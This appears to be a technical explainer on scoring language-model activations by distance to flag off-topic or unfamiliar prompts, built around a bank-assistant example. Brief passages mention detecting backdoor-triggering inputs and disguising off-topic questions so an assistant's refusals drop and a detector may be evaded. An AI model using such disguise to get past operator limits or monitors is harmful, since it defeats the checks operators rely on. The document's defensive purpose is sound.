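# Distance scores on language model activations for flagging unfamiliar and unanswerable prompts

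## What a distance score measures, and what "familiar" means

A distance score measures how far a prompt lies from a set of familiar prompts inside a language model. As the model processes text, each layer computes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). This vector is called a hidden state, or activation. Prompts of the same kind tend to produce hidden states that lie close together, so a vector far from those of the familiar prompts probably comes from a different kind of prompt. A system can then abstain by declining to answer or passing the question on. Researchers first studied the detection of unfamiliar inputs, called out-of-distribution detection, in image classification and later in text.

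### From a bank's prompts to a decision

A bank might have an assistant that handles questions about cards, balances and fees. A customer asks it, "What is the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen for an adult?" The bank did not build the assistant for this and would prefer that it decline.

The obvious remedy is to write the restriction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by giving 21 such assistants, including a banking helper, exam questions on unrelated subjects and counting refusals. In English, Llama-3.1 (8B) refused 25.47% of these questions and Qwen-3 (235B) refused 99.32%. Mistral (24B) refused 99.91%, but it accepted only 73.14% of the questions it should have answered. How well the instruction works therefore depends heavily on the model. A distance score is a separate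 check that does not rely on the model following the instruction. It works in five steps.

1. The bank collects a reference set, say 5,000 questions that customers have asked and that fall within the assistant's job.
2. It runs each question through the model and stores one vector per question. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, that vector is 4,096 numbers long.
3. It either summarises the stored vectors (by their mean and their spread, for instance) or simply keeps them all.
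4. It scores some further bank questions that it left out of the reference set, and picks a threshold *τ* under which 95% of them fall.
5. When a new prompt *x* arrives, the system computes its distance *d*(*x*). It answers if *d*(*x*) ≤ *τ* and abstains otherwise.

If the threshold is 24 and the ibuprofen question scores 31, the assistant abstains. The distance can be Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, cosine or nearest-neighbour, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

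Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, use essentially this recipe with RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, without training it further on the familiar data. Their score has the opposite sign, so a high value means familiar. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the same outline with current decoder-only models, which read text from left to right and predict the next token, but to detect inputs that trigger hidden misbehaviour. The method measures how the vector at the prompt's last token changes from one layer to the next, instead of the vector itself. It compares these changes with means and standard deviations from calibration data, and abstains when the score is above a threshold.

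Every version of the score measures distance between vectors, so it can only detect differences that those vectors encode. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, so the two overlapped in its vectors. A language model learns from far more varied data, which makes such a crude failure less likely, but the same reasoning applies to fine distinctions that training has not required the model to encode.

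Deliberate disguise may be a greater worry for the bank. Lei and colleagues also had a model rewrite each exam question as a routine task in the assistant's own field, without changing its substance. Qwen-3 (235B)'s refusal rate fell from 99.32% to 28.70%. In a two-dimensional plot of the prompts for one assistant, the centre of the rewritten questions had moved towards the centre of the legitimate ones. Such plots distort distances, and the study did not compute a distance score, so this is only weak evidence that wording which misleads the model could also bring a prompt under the threshold.

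### Choosing the reference set

Researchers use a stand-in for the pretraining data, the text from which the model first learned, as the reference set. The pretraining data is too large to handle easily, and developers rarely publish it. It also covers so many subjects that few prompts would count as far from it. Uppaal and colleagues state in a footnote that they define familiar data by the dataset at hand for the application, not by the pretraining data. A large distance for the ibuprofen question is therefore no evidence that the model, which was almost certainly trained on many texts about ibuprofen, lacks medical knowledge.

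With the bank's own customer questions as the reference set, a large distance means that people do not usually ask this here. A broader set of prompts changes the verdict. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, assembled about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections of instructions and treated anything far from them as a potential threat. Against that set the ibuprofen question would probably look ordinary. Their definition of the unfamiliar class takes in adversarial prompts, toxic content and off-topic queries, and a single number cannot tell a developer which of these has arrived. (Their vectors also come from three separate text-embedding models and not from the hidden states of the model that answers.)

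When the reference set comes from a fine-tuning set, the examples used to train the model further for one task, a large distance means something else, namely that the model has had little practice with this kind of input. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a summariser on BBC News articles and used 10,000 of those examples as the reference set. They were concerned about failures on unfamiliar input, such as the summariser sometimes producing "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of a CNN article.

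One can also restrict the reference set to prompts the model answered correctly. *LPDS* (2026) does this with variations of a problem and measures how far a new variation lies from the correctly answered ones. A large distance then means that the new variation is unlike those the model gets right. This is closer to what most users care about, but somebody has to mark the answers first.

The last common stand-in is a document collection. A retrieval-augmented system looks up passages in the collection and uses them to answer, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) compares each query with the documents to predict whether they are relevant to it. If the bank's assistant worked from a help centre, the ibuprofen question would be far from its articles. A legitimate question about a savings account that the bank launched last week and has not yet written up might also be far from them.

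A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, needs labelled examples of both classes, such as familiar and unfamiliar prompts or right and wrong answers. A distance score needs only the reference set, with no examples of what it should flag. This distinction is not absolute, because a reference set of correct answers already relies on labels, and *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a detector that can train without unfamiliar examples but can also use them when they are available.

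### Unfamiliar, unanswerable, or likely to go wrong

A bank that wants its assistant to abstain at the right times has to distinguish three questions: whether the prompt is unlike the reference set, whether it has an answer, and whether this model will get it right. The ibuprofen question is unlike the reference set, but it has a well-established answer that many models would give correctly.

"What will the overdraft rate be on 1 March 2031?" is the reverse case. It is an ordinary bank question in subject and wording, but nobody knows the answer.

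The third prompt is "I owe £2,340 at 19.9% a year, compounded daily. How much interest will I owe after 47 days?" The topic is familiar and an answer exists (£60.72), but a small model may well get the arithmetic wrong. A distance score built on the bank's prompts would probably flag the ibuprofen question but not the other two.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) also distinguish between unanswerable questions, questions a model would get wrong, and outliers. A question is unanswerable if no system or person could infer the answer from the given passage. In what they call selective prediction, a model should abstain when its own answer would be wrong. Detecting outliers is a separate task, and they argue that abstaining on every outlier would be too conservative because models answer a fair share of unfamiliar questions correctly.

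Kamath and colleagues trained a question-answering model on the SQuAD dataset and tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from other datasets. Rejecting every question from the other datasets would limit the model to half the mixture, whereas a perfect selector, one that knew in advance which answers were wrong, would let it answer 74.92% at 80% accuracy. With a second model trained to predict errors, the system answered 56.1% at the same accuracy, compared with 48.2% when it abstained whenever the model gave its own answer a low probability.

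Ren and colleagues measured how well a distance score tracks the quality of summaries. They had people rate summaries from one to five and computed Kendall's *τ*, a rank correlation that is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Among BBC articles, which were familiar to the summariser, the correlation between closeness to the reference set and the ratings was 0.015. It rose to 0.336 when the sample also included articles and dialogues from other sources. The distance helped separate sources the model summarised well from sources it summarised badly, but it was almost useless for identifying poor summaries of BBC articles. The probability that the model assigned to its own output did better on those articles, with a correlation of 0.256.

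*Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), lists three grounds for declining: the query cannot be answered, the model lacks confidence in its response, or the query or response conflicts with human values. Unfamiliarity, measured as distance from a reference set, is not among them. This seems right for a general assistant, since an unfamiliar prompt calls for caution only if it makes a bad answer more likely. The bank's case differs because the operator has told the assistant to stay within its purpose, so Lei and colleagues count any answer to an off-topic question as a failure, even a harmless one. There, distance is directly relevant to the decision to decline, provided that the reference set covers what the operator means to allow.

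### Far and near shift

Unfamiliar prompts are usually harder to detect the closer they are to the reference set. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call it far shift when the new prompts come from another domain, and near shift when they come from the same domain but belong to classes missing from the reference set. The ibuprofen question is a far shift for the bank. In the paper's near-shift example, also from banking, the reference set holds requests to transfer money and the new prompt is "What is in my bank accounts?" For their tests, Liu and colleagues treated half of the banking intents in a public dataset as familiar and the other half as unfamiliar.

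Uppaal and colleagues use the terms out-of-domain and same-domain shift for roughly the same contrast. Where to draw the boundary is a matter of judgement, and papers differ. Ren and colleagues call news from another publisher near and online forum posts far, and support this by counting shared word sequences. Uppaal and colleagues treat IMDB and SST-2, two collections of film reviews, as an out-of-domain pair because the texts come from different sources, whereas Liu and colleagues leave IMDB out of the unfamiliar data when SST-2 is the reference set, because both are sentiment-analysis tasks. A result for "far" shift is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which datasets were used.

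### AUROC and FPR95 on ten prompts

Two measures appear in nearly every evaluation of these scores. Suppose the bank tries its detector on five questions that belong to the assistant's job and five that do not, and gets these (invented) distances:

| Prompt | Bank question | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| How do I activate my new card? | yes | 11 |
| How do I check my balance? | yes | 13 |
| How do I reset my app password? | yes | 14 |
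| Where do I freeze a lost card? | yes | 17 |
| How do I get a deposit back from my landlord? | no | 19 |
| Will a dentist fix a broken tooth the same day? | no | 21 |
| Can I bring leftover euros to a branch? | yes | 24 |
| How do I say "no onions" in French? | no | 29 |
| What is the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen for an adult? | no | 31 |
| Which planet has the most moons? | no | 38 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar prompt has a larger distance than a randomly chosen familiar one. Here the unfamiliar prompt has the larger distance in 23 of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 23/25 = 0.92. The two exceptions are the pairs that match the euros prompt with the landlord prompt and with the dentist prompt. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. A value below 0.5 means that unfamiliar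 prompts tend to have smaller distances than familiar ones. Ren and colleagues found this with a translation model, where one distance score had an AUROC of 0.389 on legal texts, which share much of their vocabulary with the training data.

FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95%) is the share of unfamiliar prompts accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. With only five familiar prompts, the threshold must accept all of them, so it is 24. The landlord and dentist questions score below 24, so the FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

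So a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 still accepts two out of five prompts that it should stop. Without one unusual bank question, the one about euros, both measures would be perfect. Real evaluations show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.896 for LLaMA-7B with the Mahalanobis distance on the banking intents, but at the 95% threshold the detector accepts 56.8% of the unfamiliar prompts.

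Papers differ on which class counts as positive. Ren and colleagues treat unfamiliar prompts as positive, while Uppaal and colleagues and Liu and colleagues treat familiar prompts as positive. Switching the positive class doesn't change AUROC if the sign of the score changes too. Otherwise, the 0.92 above becomes 0.08.

FPR95 depends on which group of prompts counts as positive. Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the harmful prompts, then count the safe prompts that the system wrongly flags. On the bank's ten prompts, catching all five unfamiliar ones means flagging every score of 19 or higher, including the familiar question about euros. That is one familiar prompt out of five, so the figure becomes 20% instead of 40%, with the same detector and data. Confusingly, Liu and colleagues call their version the false alarm rate, although it counts unfamiliar prompts that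 raised no alarm. The two definitions also require different data. The bank can set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar prompts using only its own customers' questions, but a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar prompts requires a representative sample of them, which the bank is unlikely to have before the assistant goes live.

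## How a prompt becomes one vector in a decoder-only model

A decoder-only model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so whoever builds a distance score has to choose one of these vectors, or an average of several, to stand for the prompt. The model first splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each. The layers then revise these vectors in turn, and each layer adds its own output to what it received:

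*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁)

Here *h*ₗ is a table with one row per token, and *F*ₗ is the computation in layer *l*. The attention part of that computation mixes information between tokens, and the rest works on each token separately. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so if the ibuprofen question splits into 14 tokens, the model computes 14 × 32 = 448 vectors for it.

### Last token, first token or average

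In a decoder-only model, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The vector at "maximum" in the ibuprofen question therefore reflects only "What is the maximum". Most researchers use the last token's vector because it is the only one that depends on the whole prompt. The first token is the worst choice because many models place a fixed start marker there, and since nothing comes before it, its vector is the same for every prompt.

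RoBERTa is an encoder, so its attention runs in both directions and even the first token's vector can reflect the whole sentence. The first token is a special one for classification, and earlier work on unfamiliar text used its vector to represent the sentence. Liu and colleagues switched to the last token's vector when they moved to LLaMA.

The alternative is mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all tokens. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the options on a RoBERTa model they had fine-tuned on film reviews, with newsgroup posts as the unfamiliar text. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.905 with the first token's vector from the last layer, 0.932 with the average over all tokens in that layer, and 0.9999 with the average over all tokens and all 12 layers. The gain came mostly from differences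 in style and length between sources. When the unfamiliar texts were news stories on new topics from the same collection, the AUROC rose only from 0.834 to 0.838.

These results don't transfer directly to decoder-only models, where an average mixes the last token's vector with vectors that reflect only the opening words. Researchers still use mean pooling in these models. For example, *LinguaMap* (2026) averages over all tokens at each layer to compare a prompt with its translation. But in many models the average also includes a few very large values that have little to do with the prompt's content, as described below.

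### The tokens after the user's text

Chat models receive the user's message inside a template, fixed marker tokens that show where the message starts and ends and where the reply begins. The last token of the input therefore belongs to the template. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, read the hidden states at the template tokens that follow the user's text. They reason that these tokens reflect the model's state after it has processed the whole input and just before it starts to reply.

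Without a template, prompts can also end differently, for example in "adult", a question mark or a typing error, and part of the distance between their vectors comes from those endings. A template gives every prompt the same final token. Liu and colleagues do the same with a plain text frame that puts the word "Output" after each input.

The last token's vector also depends on everything before the user's text, including the system prompt. If the bank rewrites its system prompt, it should recompute the reference vectors, because some of the measured distance would otherwise come from the rewrite.

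### Which layer

According to Lavi and colleagues, earlier research found that lower layers mainly capture word patterns, middle layers abstract meaning, and upper layers the task at hand. In their own experiments on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, they chose the layer using a separate validation set, and it was always near the middle. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, where the similarity between hidden states of task-related inputs rises to a plateau in the middle layers and falls in the final ones.

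Finding the layer that best separates familiar from unfamiliar prompts requires some unfamiliar prompts, which distance scores are supposed to do without. Chen, Bi and colleagues therefore considered the search infeasible and averaged all the layers instead. When they did search for the best combination on the test data, it beat the plain average by only 0.3%. A bank that wants to pick a single layer can write a few hundred off-topic prompts to compare layers, but it should measure the detector's performance on different ones, because the chosen layer will look better than it is on the prompts used to choose it.

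### Vectors that point the same way

One might expect the vectors of unrelated prompts to point in unrelated directions. In many models they don't. The vectors share a large common component and so crowd into a narrow cone, a property that researchers call anisotropy. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity. For two vectors *u* and *v*,

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ *u*ₖ*v*ₖ / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where *k* runs over the coordinates and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the vectors *z*₁ to *z*ₙ of *n* prompts,

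anisotropy = (1 / (*n*² − *n*)) × the sum of cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) over all *i* ≠ *j*.

A value near 0 means that the vectors spread out in all directions. Some papers average over random pairs of tokens instead of prompts.

The average cosine between hidden states varies a great deal between models and layers. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), random pairs of hidden states from Qwen3 models have an average cosine of 0.99 or more in some layers, but the average drops sharply in the last two layers. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports 0.74 for CodeLlama and 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder at the layer where each is lowest. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last hidden states of different prompts and reports about 0.2 for Llama and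 Mistral models and about 0.8 for Pythia.

Liu and colleagues found much lower anisotropy in LLaMA-7B than in RoBERTa, and they credit this for the good performance of their cosine score. They measured it at the last layer. Given Qwen3's profile, a cosine score that works well at the last layer could do much worse a few layers earlier unless one first removes the common component.

Detection can still be possible when the average cosine is high. If the common component is exactly the same in every vector, it pushes all the cosines towards 1, but their order still depends mostly on the other coordinates. The useful differences are then in the third or fourth decimal place. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) distinguishes this case from a worse one, in which a large coordinate also varies from token to token and so determines which pairs look similar.

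### A few very large coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates dominated the average cosine similarity in the later layers of all four language models they tested, GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They measured how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to the cosine, averaged over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average. They then removed the largest contributors and checked how well the remaining coordinates predicted the original cosines. After they removed one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the rest explained only 2.8% of the variance in those cosines. After they removed three from GPT-2's final layer, the rest explained 23.2%. Deleting these coordinates hardly changed the words GPT-2 and XLNet predicted, so the cosine in these models mostly reflected coordinates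 that had little effect on the output.

Newer and larger models also have extreme values on particular tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Such values appeared only in two coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting four of them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average over 100 texts left it at 68.94%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these values, but they are nearly constant, so they add almost no information about the prompt to a distance score.

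Very large activations are a particular problem for mean pooling. A value of 2,600 at the starting token adds 130 to the average of a 20-token prompt but only 65 to that of a 40-token prompt, while most other coordinates are below 1. The distance between two averages would then depend mainly on the lengths of the prompts. Leaving out the starting token helps, although in LLaMA2-7B the first full stop causes the same problem. If a one-sentence prompt ends in a full stop, this could also affect the last token's vector, which is another reason to take the vector from a template token.

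Most current open models still have massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 models and found them in 20 (*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, 2026). The largest activation was 17,664 in Qwen3-8B, 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b and 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B. Qwen3.5 is the main exception. Its peaks range from the hundreds to the low thousands, and three of its four versions don't meet the criterion for massive activations. In Llama-3-8B, the bank's model, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) locates the extreme values in coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062.

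Other coordinates are large at nearly every token, so choosing a different token does not avoid them. Sun and colleagues counted 10 of these in LLaMA2-7B, all different from the coordinates of the massive activations. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) finds that such coordinates in the last layer of many modern models raise the probability of common words. This helps predict text but has little to do with a prompt's topic, such as banking.

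Storing activations in fewer bits can also distort them. The common 16-bit number format cannot hold values above about 65,500, and Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, had to run the Gemma 3 models in 32-bit format because their hidden states exceed that limit. In compression to 8 bits, a few huge values can stretch the scale and leave too few steps for the ordinary ones. This may partly explain why, in Liu and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-7B with film reviews as the reference set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 0.991 at 32 bits and 0.990 at 16 bits but only 0.955 at 8 bits.

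### Subtracting the mean and standardising

A small invented example shows how one large coordinate affects a cosine. Suppose that the vectors have three coordinates, of which only the second and third encode the subject:

- activating a card: (110, 2, 1)
- checking a balance: (90, 1, 2)
- the ibuprofen dose: (110, −2, −1)

Over a broad mix of prompts, the mean is (100, 0, 0) and the standard deviations are 10, 1 and 1. Centring subtracts the mean, which turns the card vector into (10, 2, 1). Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, which gives (1, 2, 1).

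| Cosine between the card question and | Raw vectors | After subtracting the mean | After standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| the balance question | 0.9999 | −0.91 | 0.50 |
| the ibuprofen question | 0.9992 | 0.90 | −0.67 |

On the raw vectors both cosines are almost 1, because the first coordinate contributes 9,900 of the 9,904 in the sum of products for the card and balance questions. Subtracting the mean makes the comparison worse here. The first coordinate still varies far more than the others, so the card question now looks close to the ibuprofen prompt and opposite to the balance question. Standardising puts the three coordinates on the same scale, which places the card question closer to the balance question than to the ibuprofen prompt. If the first coordinate had been 100 in all three prompts, subtracting the mean would have been enough, giving cosines of 0.80 and −1.

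Timkey and van Schijndel found the same effect in real models when they compared cosine similarities with human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean improved the match in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have exceptionally high variance. Standardising helped almost everywhere and made the final layers match human ratings about as well as the middle ones. Cosine similarity may therefore be part of the reason final layers have a poor reputation, although this evidence comes from small models and from word similarity.

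The effect of standardising in a larger model depends on the data. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) ranked similarities from LLaMA2 before and after standardising. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96 on one set of English sentences and 0.65 on another.

Before taking cosines, the bank should subtract a mean computed from a broad collection of text, not just from its own customers' questions. Subtracting the mean of banking questions would remove what those questions have in common, which is what the score should detect. Even after centring, irrelevant features such as length can still affect the similarity. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, the similarity between code and English still tracked the length of the code after centring, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. A reference set of short questions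 may therefore make any long prompt look unfamiliar, whatever its subject.

### Access to the hidden states

Building this vector requires access to the model's hidden states. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma can record them during normal processing. The provider of a closed model usually returns only text, so the bank would need the provider to supply the vectors or compute the score.

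The usual substitute is a separate embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector and can be run by the bank alongside the closed model. Chen, Bi and colleagues tested two older families of embedding models, SBERT and SimCSE, with four reference datasets. SBERT's FPR95 averaged 11.5%, and the three SimCSE and SBERT versions they used without further training ranged up to 28.6%. The fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier's own hidden states, averaged over all tokens and layers, gave an FPR95 of 3.1%.

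An embedding model can still place the ibuprofen question far from the bank's prompts, which may be all the bank wants. But the distance depends on what the embedding model encodes. Two prompts with similar embeddings may be far apart in the closed model's hidden states, and a small distance is no evidence that the closed model was trained on that kind of question.

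## Mahalanobis, relative, cosine and nearest-neighbour scores

All four scores use a vector *x* for the new prompt and vectors *z*₁ to *z*ₙ for the *n* reference prompts, all from the same layer and token position. They differ in what the system stores about the reference vectors and how it measures distance from them.

### The formulas

The Mahalanobis distance reduces the reference set to its mean *μ* and its covariance matrix *S*, the table of how each pair of coordinates varies together:

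*d*²(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *S*⁻¹ is the inverse of *S*, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Most papers use this squared form and still call it the distance. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each coordinate's squared difference from the mean by that coordinate's variance and adds up the results. If they are correlated, the same sum applies along other axes, the eigenvectors of *S*, which are directions along which the reference vectors vary without correlation:

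*d*²(*x*) = ℓ₁²/λ₁ + ℓ₂²/λ₂ + … + ℓ_D²/λ_D

*D* is the number of coordinates, ℓⱼ is how far *x* lies from the mean along direction *j*, and λⱼ is the variance of the reference vectors in that direction. A deviation therefore increases the distance more in directions where the reference vectors vary little.

The score assumes that the reference vectors form one Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. Under that assumption, half of *d*² equals the negative logarithm of the probability density at *x*, up to a constant.

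Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a version for image classifiers that uses a separate mean *μ*_c for each class *c* and one covariance matrix for all of them:

*d*²(*x*) = the smallest value, over all classes *c*, of (*x* − *μ*_c)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*_c)

The system estimates *S* from the differences between each reference vector and the mean of its class. Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian assumption by showing that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to the same formula for class probabilities that a neural classifier uses in its last layer. This makes the assumption plausible for a classifier's own classes, but it gives little reason to expect the same of prompts to a language model that was not trained to classify them. The assumption does not hold exactly even for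 classifiers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) statistically tested an image classifier's vectors and rejected normality for every class. A score can still rank prompts usefully when its assumption is only roughly true.

The relative Mahalanobis distance needs a second, broader collection of prompts, the background set, with its own mean *μ*₀ and covariance matrix *S*₀. The system computes both distances and subtracts one from the other:

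*r*(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*) − (*x* − *μ*₀)ᵀ *S*₀⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*₀)

If both sets are Gaussian, *r* measures how much better the background set explains *x* than the reference set does. The two sets differ in spread, which adds a constant, so they do not explain *x* equally well at *r* = 0. The threshold must still come from held-out customer questions.

The cosine score ignores the lengths of the vectors. Its simplest version is cos(*x*, *μ*), the cosine between the prompt's vector and the reference mean, and it assumes that familiar prompts cluster around one direction. It fails if the system has centred the vectors on the reference mean instead of a broader one, since *μ* then becomes the zero vector, which has no direction. Cho, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble*, use the other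 common version, the cosine to the most similar reference vector:

*s*(*x*) = the largest value, over all *i*, of cos(*x*, *z*ᵢ)

This version allows the activations of familiar prompts to point in many directions, but a single stray prompt in the reference set makes any prompt close to it score as familiar.

The nearest-neighbour score reduces that risk by using the *k*-th closest reference vector instead of the closest. Sun, Ming and colleagues first scale every vector to unit length, *x̂* = *x*/‖*x*‖, then sort the distances from *x̂* to all the scaled reference vectors and take the *k*-th smallest:

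*r*ₖ(*x*) = ‖*x̂* − *ẑ*₍ₖ₎‖

For two vectors of unit length, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(*x̂*, *ẑ*), so with *k* = 1 this score ranks prompts exactly as the nearest cosine does. The score doesn't require the reference set to have a particular shape, but it assumes that unfamiliar prompts land where familiar ones are sparse and that equal differences matter equally in every direction.

In their tests, removing the scaling worsened the FPR95 of an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, by 61 percentage points. The classifier gave familiar images longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, so the vectors of familiar images could lie far apart even when they pointed in similar directions. In a language model, a few very large coordinates can dominate a vector's length, which is a reason to standardise the coordinates before scaling.

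The best *k* depends on the size of the reference set. Sun, Ming and colleagues used *k* = 50 with 50,000 images in ten classes and *k* = 200 with 50,000 images in a hundred classes. At the same proportions, the bank could start with a *k* between 5 and 20 for its 5,000 questions. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the same method and sets the threshold from the reference vectors' own *k*-th distances. This requires leaving each vector out of its own list of neighbours, because otherwise its first neighbour would be itself, at distance zero.

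### Storage and computing time

For the bank's 5,000 questions and the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3-8B, at four bytes per number, the requirements are roughly these:

| Score | What the system stores | Size | Multiplications per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one mean or ten | the mean or means and *S*⁻¹ | 67 MB | 17 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | two means, *S*⁻¹ and *S*₀⁻¹ | 134 MB | 34 million |
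| Cosine to the mean | one vector | 16 KB | under 10,000 |
| Nearest cosine or *k*-th neighbour | all 5,000 vectors | 82 MB | 20 million |

Scoring against ten means takes hardly more compute than scoring against one, because the system multiplies *x* by *S*⁻¹ once and then compares the result with each mean. Both take little compute compared with running the model, which uses most of its eight billion weights for every token.

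The neighbour score takes longer to compute as the reference set grows, but the Mahalanobis score does not. Even so, with about a million stored ImageNet images, Sun, Ming and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image with the neighbour score and 35.8 with Mahalanobis, compared with 7.0 for classification alone. Keeping a random 1% of the images and reducing *k* in proportion, from 1,000 to 10, cut the neighbour time to 7.0 milliseconds. In the better of their two classifiers, this raised FPR95 only from 38.5% to 39.2%. A bank with millions of past questions could probably keep a sample of them too.

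### Three prompts scored by hand

Suppose that the model's vectors have only two coordinates and the reference set holds four prompts, at (10, 1), (10, −1), (30, 1) and (30, −1). Their mean is (20, 0), the variances are 100 and 1, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. There are three new prompts, A at (30, 0), B at (20, 5) and C at (2, 0).

The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared difference by its variance:

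- A: (30 − 20)²/100 + 0²/1 = 1
- B: 0²/100 + 5²/1 = 25
- C: (2 − 20)²/100 + 0²/1 = 3.24

A and C lie in the same direction from the origin as the mean, so their cosine to the mean is exactly 1. B's is 20/√(20² + 5²) = 0.970. The nearest-neighbour score first scales every point to length 1, so only the angle matters. A and C have angle 0, and their closest reference points, (30, 1) and (30, −1), are 0.033 radians away. B has angle 0.245, and its closest reference point, (10, 1), has angle 0.100, so they are 0.145 radians apart.

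The table also includes the Euclidean distance to the mean for comparison. The threshold is simply the most extreme score among the four reference points.

| Score | A | B | C | Most extreme reference point | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis | 1 | 25 | 3.24 | 2 | B and C |
| Euclidean to the mean | 10 | 5 | 18 | 10.05 | C |
| Cosine to the mean | 1 | 0.970 | 1 | 0.995 | B |
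| Nearest neighbour on the unit circle, *k* = 1 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.033 | 0.066 | B |

Euclidean distance ranks C as the strangest prompt and B as the most ordinary, because it does not account for how little the reference set varies in the second coordinate. Mahalanobis distance, which does, ranks B as the strangest by a wide margin. Both angle-based scores also flag B, but they give C and A the same value, so no threshold can separate the two. C differs from the reference set only in its distance from the origin, which these scores ignore.

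On the unscaled vectors, the nearest-neighbour distances would be 1 for A, 10.8 for B and 8.1 for C, and the score would flag both B and C. Scaling to unit length therefore relies on length being mostly noise. Scaling improved results on the image classifiers, but in this example it hides a prompt that the other scores can detect.

### Why a background set helps

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, introduced the relative distance for classifiers after finding that the plain distance often failed on near shift. In their explanation, each direction adds about 1 on average to the squared distance of a familiar prompt, even if that direction has nothing to do with what makes the prompt familiar. With 4,096 Gaussian directions, the total would average about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90 across familiar prompts.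 An unfamiliar prompt that differs in only a few directions has to differ by enough to be detectable against that variation.

They isolated the effect in a simulation with 1,024 coordinates. The first coordinate was near −1 for one familiar class and near 1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The other 1,023 coordinates were noise around zero. The unfamiliar vectors differed only in the first coordinate, which was near −3 or 3, eight standard deviations from the closest class mean. That difference adds about 8² = 64 to a vector's squared distance, but the noise coordinates add about 1,023 to the squared distance of every vector, with a standard deviation of about 45. The scores of the two groups therefore overlapped, and the AUROC was 0.831.

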